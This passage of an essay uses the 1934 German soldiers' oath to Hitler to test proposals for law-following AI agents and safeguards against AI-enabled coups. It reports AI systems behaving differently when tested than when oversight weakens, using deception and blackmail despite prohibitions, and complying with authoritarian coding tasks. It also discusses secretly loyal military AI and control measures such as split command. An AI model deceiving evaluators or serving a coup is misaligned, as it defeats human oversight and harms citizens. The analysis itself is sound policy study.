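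A henchman has no respect for rules and obeys the law only when doing so is advantageous. Officers who swore the soldiers' oath, by contrast, were supposed to treat obedience to Hitler as a matter of conscience and honour, much as Hart's law-abiding citizen treats obedience to the law. In both cases, the leader could still expect an illegal order to be obeyed.

The AI agents that might replace today's soldiers and officials correspond to the soldiers and officials of 1934, and whoever orders or designs those agents corresponds to Blomberg, the defence minister. In the robot scenario the head of state demands obedience, but in 1934 Blomberg offered it, hoping for a favour for the army. The scenario therefore leaves out the risk that a minister or contractor who wanted to please a president could build personal loyalty into a military AI system before the president asked for it.

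A person who has sworn an oath can still break it, as Stauffenberg and Beck both did. The oath appealed to their consciences, which eventually gave them reasons to disobey. This is the main difference between them and an AI system built to obey one person, which might have no equivalent of a conscience and might never refuse.

Hitler also had no reliable way to find out which of his officers would turn against him. A leader with AI forces might be able to find out in advance which systems would. Davidson and colleagues point out that a coup becomes much less risky for someone who can reliably assess which systems would support it. A president could order tests to find out, or ask an AI adviser that nobody else can use.

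The oath would also have ended with Hitler's death, whereas Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of a successful coup could use AI systems to pursue their goals far into the future. The leaders could also use AI to replace the people who had helped them, and would then not need anyone's consent.

But very few Germans refused the oath, and most officers obeyed Hitler to the end. Human disobedience was a weak protection, so replacing people with machines would have removed less protection than the general argument suggests. Consistency makes a machine dangerous when it obeys a person, but could make it better than people if it follows the law. Many German soldiers obeyed criminal orders, whereas a reliable law-following agent and every copy of it would refuse such orders every time.

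All of this assumes that developers can produce the behaviour they intend. O'Keefe and colleagues stress that current training methods give no strong guarantee of this and often fail in leading models. An AI might therefore not behave as intended, whether its developers built it to obey a dictator or to follow the law.

### Written rules and proposals

Some developers had written rules about the law before either paper was published. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said that they must comply with applicable laws and "must not engage in illegal activity". The 2023 version of Anthropic's constitution, a comparable document, told its model Claude to prefer responses with the least connection to illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. These wordings are old, and OpenAI had issued another version by April 2025. Davidson and colleagues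 wrote that month that the rules then governing AI behaviour were not designed to prevent coups.

A 2024 draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI listed "lawlessness" among the tendencies that developers of the riskiest models should consider, and defined it as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in the same position would have. Bills introduced in New York and Illinois in early 2025 included in their definitions of serious harm from AI some cases where a model does something that would be a crime if a human did it. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar definition in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

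For government, O'Keefe and colleagues propose that before using an AI agent in a sensitive role, an agency should have to test whether it follows the law reliably enough. In a shorter version of the argument for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, they say such agents should refuse to violate a core set of prohibitions, including constitutional and criminal law. They compare the test to rules about people. The FBI and the armed forces, for instance, generally do not employ convicted felons. As a backstop, Congress could let people sue the federal government for harm done by its AI henchmen, and courts could strike down orders that henchmen issued.

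A government could avoid the problem by keeping AI agents out of such roles. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on this but give several reasons for doubt. The public would lose faster and better services, and officials may need AI to supervise the AI systems of private companies. Foreign rivals might also adopt agents without hesitation and pressure the government to follow.

Davidson and colleagues also include "follow the law" in their rules, but they do not rely on it alone. They want control over military AI spread widely enough that no single person can direct enough systems for a coup. Orders could pass through human officers, each commanding only a small group of machines, or orders to large groups could require approval from several senior people, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. They also want armies to use systems from several independent developers, and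 governments to use AI that does not work for a political party. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

The 1934 oath had the opposite effect to the first of these rules. It bound every soldier directly to Hitler, so no officer between them could claim a competing loyalty. If an army divided control of its machines among many people, those people could still refuse orders, even if every machine always obeyed its own commander.

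O'Keefe and colleagues still prefer law to the obvious alternative of having developers give their agents moral values. They cite Google's Gemini image generator, which in early 2024 portrayed German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse because of the company's efforts to make its pictures more diverse. Many people concluded that companies were building their employees' politics into their products. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has a better claim to general acceptance because elected representatives make it and independent courts interpret it and can strike it down. They limit this claim to republics, where people choose their lawmakers. They also don't claim that agents should never reason about ethics or that law will always be enough.

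## What a law-following agent would have done in August 1934

Suppose the defence ministry had used an AI agent that followed German law, and that on 2 August 1934 Blomberg told it to obey Hitler unconditionally from then on. Nobody had repealed the constitution of 1919, so Germany was still formally a republic. But Hitler's cabinet now made almost all of its laws, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue for law-following in countries where people choose their lawmakers. The case is harder than the ones they had in mind, but it is still a fair test because an elected leader who set out to become a dictator would probably try to change the law.

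### Whether Hitler was lawfully head of state

The oath described Hitler as commander-in-chief. The constitution gave the supreme command to the president, so the agent would have to decide whether Hitler had lawfully acquired the president's powers. His claim rested on the law merging the offices of president and chancellor, which the cabinet had approved the evening before. The Bundesarchiv minutes record no objection to the law's legality, only a disagreement about whether every minister should sign it.

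The Enabling Act let cabinet laws depart from the constitution, but they could not alter the Reichstag (parliament) or the Reichsrat (the chamber of the state governments) as institutions, and the president's rights were to "remain unaffected". According to Schneider's *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953), the government conceded these limits because it needed votes. On a plain reading of the Act, the cabinet could not abolish the presidency.

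The president served as a check on the chancellor because he could dismiss him, and the merger removed that check by giving the power to the chancellor himself. A lawyer defending the merger could reply that the president's rights had survived intact and passed to Hitler, or that the clause protected only Hindenburg and the merger took effect only when Hindenburg died, but neither argument answers this objection.

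The law on rebuilding the Reich, which the Reichstag passed on 30 January 1934, gave the cabinet a better argument. Its fourth article allowed the government to make new constitutional law, with no exceptions. The commentators Kluge and Krüger concluded that the law had removed the Enabling Act's limits. Two weeks after it passed, the cabinet abolished the Reichsrat with its consent, although the Enabling Act had expressly protected that body.

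The agent would then have to ask whether the January law was valid. The Reichstag that passed it consisted of Hitler's followers, because the cabinet had banned all other parties in July 1933. In Schneider's view, the ban had already transformed the Reichstag as an institution, which the Enabling Act had guaranteed would not happen. The Act was also supposed to lapse if another government replaced the current one. Alfred Hugenberg, who led Hitler's conservative coalition partner, left the cabinet in June 1933, but the general view was that the government remained the same as long as Hitler was chancellor.

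The Enabling Act had defects of its own. The government kept 81 communist deputies away from the vote, which was plainly unconstitutional, although the 444 votes in favour were still more than two thirds of all 647 elected members. In the Reichsrat, officials answerable to Hitler's government controlled Prussia's 13 government votes and Saxony's seven, although the constitutional court had ruled in October 1932 that Reich commissioners could not represent a state there. Those 20 votes were three short of the 23 needed to block the Act, and Schneider could not establish whether others were also improperly cast.

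The agent would have had to decide within hours whether the Act was valid, a question on which courts still disagreed years after the war. In 1947 a French occupation court held that an unlawfully composed parliament had passed the Act. The appeal court in Tübingen accepted this but treated the laws made under the Act as valid customary law. In 1952 West Germany's Federal Court of Justice left the Act's constitutionality open and held that a successful revolution can create valid law.

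### Which law ranks highest

| Question | If the 1919 constitution and the Enabling Act's limits rank highest | If the cabinet can make constitutional law freely |
|---|---|---|
| Was the merger law valid? | No | Yes |
| Who commanded the armed forces on 2 August? | Erwin Bumke, as acting president | Hitler |
| Did Blomberg's order create a binding oath that day? | No | No |
| Did the statute of 20 August? | Doubtful, since it treats Hitler as commander-in-chief | Yes |

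Bumke was president of the Reichsgericht, Germany's supreme court. Under a December 1932 constitutional amendment proposed by the Nazis, the holder of that post stood in whenever the German presidency fell vacant. On the stricter view, the army should have taken its orders from him until Germans elected a new president.

The agent could have judged Blomberg's order without deciding who was head of state. The oath of December 1933 was still the legal oath, and a minister's order could not change that. The agent could therefore have declined the new oath on 2 August and kept following lawful orders, because a soldier's duty to obey did not depend on the wording of his oath.

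This protection would have been very weak. Hindenburg had set the December wording by decree, so if Hitler now had the president's powers, he could probably have changed it the same way. The statute of 20 August then gave the oath a legal basis, at least for anyone who accepted the cabinet's authority. The popular vote the day before could have given an undecided agent another reason to accept Hitler's position, even though officials in some polling stations handed out ballots already marked "yes".

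### When the leader makes the law

In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, and the president ruled largely by emergency decree. Hitler's cabinet issued 218 laws in 1933 and 190 in 1934. An agent that obeyed those laws would have been obeying Hitler on most matters, even without an oath.

Respect for the law had already helped Hitler. Arnold Brecht, a senior Prussian official in 1933, believed that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup, and Schneider agrees. But because Hindenburg had appointed Hitler and parliament had passed the Enabling Act, these officials thought they had no choice in their official roles but to obey. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to respect the law too, and the officials' obedience is the strongest reason to doubt that this would be enough.

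The same problem can arise outside Nazi Germany. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson describes "executive coups", in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to concentrate power. His main example is Venezuela. An agent that accepted each change because it was formally legal could end up serving a dictator.

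O'Keefe and colleagues would give constitutional and basic criminal law priority over other rules. Giving priority to constitutional law helps little here, because the dispute was about what the constitution allowed. It would have helped more if lawyers had regarded part of the constitution as unamendable. Carl Schmitt, who later defended the Nazi regime, had argued in 1928 that amendments could not destroy the constitution's basic identity. Gerhard Anschütz and Richard Thoma, two leading constitutional lawyers, replied that the majorities required for an amendment could change anything. Their view prevailed, so an agent that relied on mainstream legal opinion would probably have accepted the Enabling Act. Germany's current constitution, adopted in West Germany in 1949, puts some principles beyond amendment, so an agent there today would have firmer grounds to refuse a similar law.

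Criminal law would have been more useful. If someone had ordered the agent to shoot General Schleicher on 30 June 1934, it would have refused because the killing was murder. On 3 July the cabinet declared only the killings of 30 June to 2 July lawful, so the agent would still have had to refuse the next such order. But a government that makes its own laws could authorise murders in advance. An agent that refused even then would be putting an older law, or a moral rule, above the law in force.

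Developers could also train agents to refuse whenever the law is seriously in doubt. On 2 August such an agent would have refused the oath, but the rule would not have settled whom it should obey instead. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI, that military systems could sit out an ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers, but in 1934 the human soldiers swore the oath. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed if a tenth of AI forces were secretly loyal to its leader and the rest did nothing. It would be safer for an agent in doubt to keep the duties it already had until someone with clear authority resolved the question. Those would include any duty to defend the constitution, though the soldiers' oath no longer contained one.

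O'Keefe and colleagues worry that an agent relying on its own legal theories might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. They consider having it defer to the courts by predicting how a court would rule, without counting on bribed judges, hidden evidence or a pardon. Davidson would also have the agent assume that the judges are acting in good faith, because otherwise it would join any coup they supported.

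Honest judges might not have ruled against Hitler. The Reichsgericht had held that a successful revolution can create valid law, and the Federal Court of Justice repeated its words in 1952. A ruling was also unlikely. The Weimar constitutional court ruled on disputes between the Reich and the states, but by August 1934 no independent state government was left to bring one. Prussia's deposed ministers had appealed to the court in February 1933, but nobody pursued the case after they gave up their posts in March. An article in the legal magazine Justice therefore goes slightly too far when it says that no body could check whether state institutions were complying with the Weimar constitution, which it calls a major defect. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that even in the United States, many rules that bind the executive will never come before a court.

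An agent could also have moral limits that no law can remove. Gauger, the prosecutor who refused the civil servants' oath, acted on his conscience and did not have to decide whether the merger law was valid. A purely law-following agent might have helped the government put down the plot of July 1944, which was treason under the law then in force. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, made the same point about American independence, which was illegal under British law. Davidson conceded that even a sensible version of law-following might lock in too much, and wondered whether agents in a constitutional crisis should weigh everyone's interests and act wisely.

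Moral limits would have made a better rule for 1934 if the agent's developers had been decent people. But the developers would have lived under Hitler's government, and he could have pressed them to give the agent a different morality. Moral limits also return to developers some of the control over an agent's values that O'Keefe and colleagues want to take away. A short list of absolute limits, such as a ban on murder, would leave developers less control than a general instruction to act wisely.

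### Legitimate civilian command

Agents that judge the law for themselves might also disobey a government that is entitled to command them. Thibeau (2025), in *Americans Should Not Tolerate an Unruly Military Elite*, makes this complaint about human officers, not AI. He argues that American officers keep their oath to the Constitution by obeying lawful orders from their superiors, up to the president, because the Constitution puts the military under elected leaders. In his view, the oath does not make an officer a constitutional scholar. He accuses Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, of using the oath to justify choosing which orders to follow. He also suspects that generals raise constitutional objections mainly when a president threatens the defence establishment.

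German history gives Thibeau's argument some support. If the Reichswehr's conservative leaders had felt free to decide what the Weimar constitution required, they might have used that freedom against an elected government. But in August 1934, deference to the head of government and his defence minister led directly to the Führer oath. Thibeau limits the duty to lawful orders, but someone still has to decide which orders are lawful.

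The US government has raised a similar objection against an AI company. Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026) describes a dispute in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

In one respect, the objection is stronger for machines than for people. A commander can replace an officer who misreads the law, but thousands of copies of an agent would all make the same mistake at once. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law requiring agents to reject some of the president's legal interpretations would intrude on his authority, since those interpretations normally bind the executive branch. They also worry that a single judge could change how every agent behaves, so they suggest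 that panels of district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first.

A short list of clear prohibitions would reduce the conflict with civilian command. An elected government has no legitimate need for an agent that will murder its opponents, and an agent that refuses to do so still leaves other decisions to the government. But such a list would have done little to stop an agent from swearing the Führer oath, because swearing it was not a crime. To refuse the oath, the agent would have needed to judge who lawfully held power, which is the kind of judgement that Thibeau least wants soldiers to make.

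### Whether developers can build such an agent and keep it that way

Everything so far assumes that the agent actually follows the law. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks the proposal is legally workable. Spanish and British law, for example, already impose duties on some investment funds that are not legal persons. She is much more doubtful about the technical side. Like O'Keefe and colleagues, she acknowledges that there is no guarantee an agent will follow the law. She also warns that it might learn "performative compliance", behaving lawfully during testing and differently once oversight weakens. She cites experiments from 2024 in which models recognised that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, and others from 2025 in which agents used deception and blackmail, often despite explicit prohibitions.

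Hernandez Delgado also asks whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may look for the nearest action that the wording does not forbid. Faced with the merger law, for example, such an agent could accept that the president's rights remained "unaffected" in Hitler's hands. To see what was wrong, it would have to understand why the constitution kept the offices of president and chancellor apart. She argues that considering the law's purpose brings back the value judgements that law-following was supposed to avoid. That is partly right, but judges often consider a statute's purpose without being free to substitute their own morality. She proposes tests to find agents whose compliance changes with the situation, training that makes lawful conduct part of a model's idea of itself, and monitoring after release.

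In March 2026, Hall tested how five models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2) responded to authoritarian requests. He wrote 138 scenarios and presented requests at six levels of difficulty, from plain ones to coding tasks whose purpose was visible only in the surrounding code. Other AI models scored each answer out of five, and he counted a score of four or more as resistance.

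Claude and GPT resisted every direct request, and Gemini resisted most of them. Grok complied with half and DeepSeek with nearly 80 per cent. When the request was spread over several turns, Claude and GPT still resisted every time, while DeepSeek always complied. In the coding tasks, all five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for. In a rare exception, Claude once refused to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents.

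The coding results matter most for the comparison with 1934. Blomberg's order looked like routine administration, replacing one form of words with another. Its modern counterpart might be a request to edit a settings file so that one person's instructions take priority over everyone else's. The models Hall tested might well have made that edit. But his test measures resistance to authoritarian requests, not obedience to law. One of his scenarios is a request for a court reform that would end judicial independence, and a parliament might be able to pass such a reform legally.

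Hall also points out that tests of a public model cannot show whether the head of an AI company could change it at will. Even a model that passed every test would follow the law only until someone retrained it, and a developer can do that without the model's agreement. Blomberg replaced the soldiers' oath in a day, but he still needed the soldiers to swear the new one, and a few people refused.

The law itself may also become easier to change. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce the law as well as obey it, and warns that legal rules could become more centralised and malleable as a result. A leader who controlled those agents could use them to draft new laws, interpret them in the leader's favour and enforce them.

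### Safeguards besides law-following

Davidson told AXRP that two independent AI companies would provide much of the protection he wants. They could train their systems separately and have them check each other for secret loyalties. A military robot could run on one company's system while the other's had the power to shut it down. He also suggests that companies deposit copies of their models in a secure place, where investigators could examine them years later with better methods. Chips could regularly check that the model in use is still the one that passed its tests.

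These measures work best against secret changes. The 1934 change was public, and the government could have ordered every supplier to make it. Davidson thinks that even a few separate American companies might be in a weak position if the executive demanded AI without safeguards.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with other agents that aren't verifiably law-following, and that AI chips could run only agents certified as such. Both ideas depend on who certifies the agents. If Hitler's government had certified them, the chips would have enforced obedience to him, so a certifying body would need to be independent of the people whose agents it approves.

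Davidson and colleagues also recommend limiting how many AI systems any one person may direct, which does not depend in the same way on anyone's reading of the law. If Blomberg had needed the separate consent of several commanders to change the oath, one of them could have stopped or delayed the change, although there is little sign that any senior general in August 1934 would have tried.
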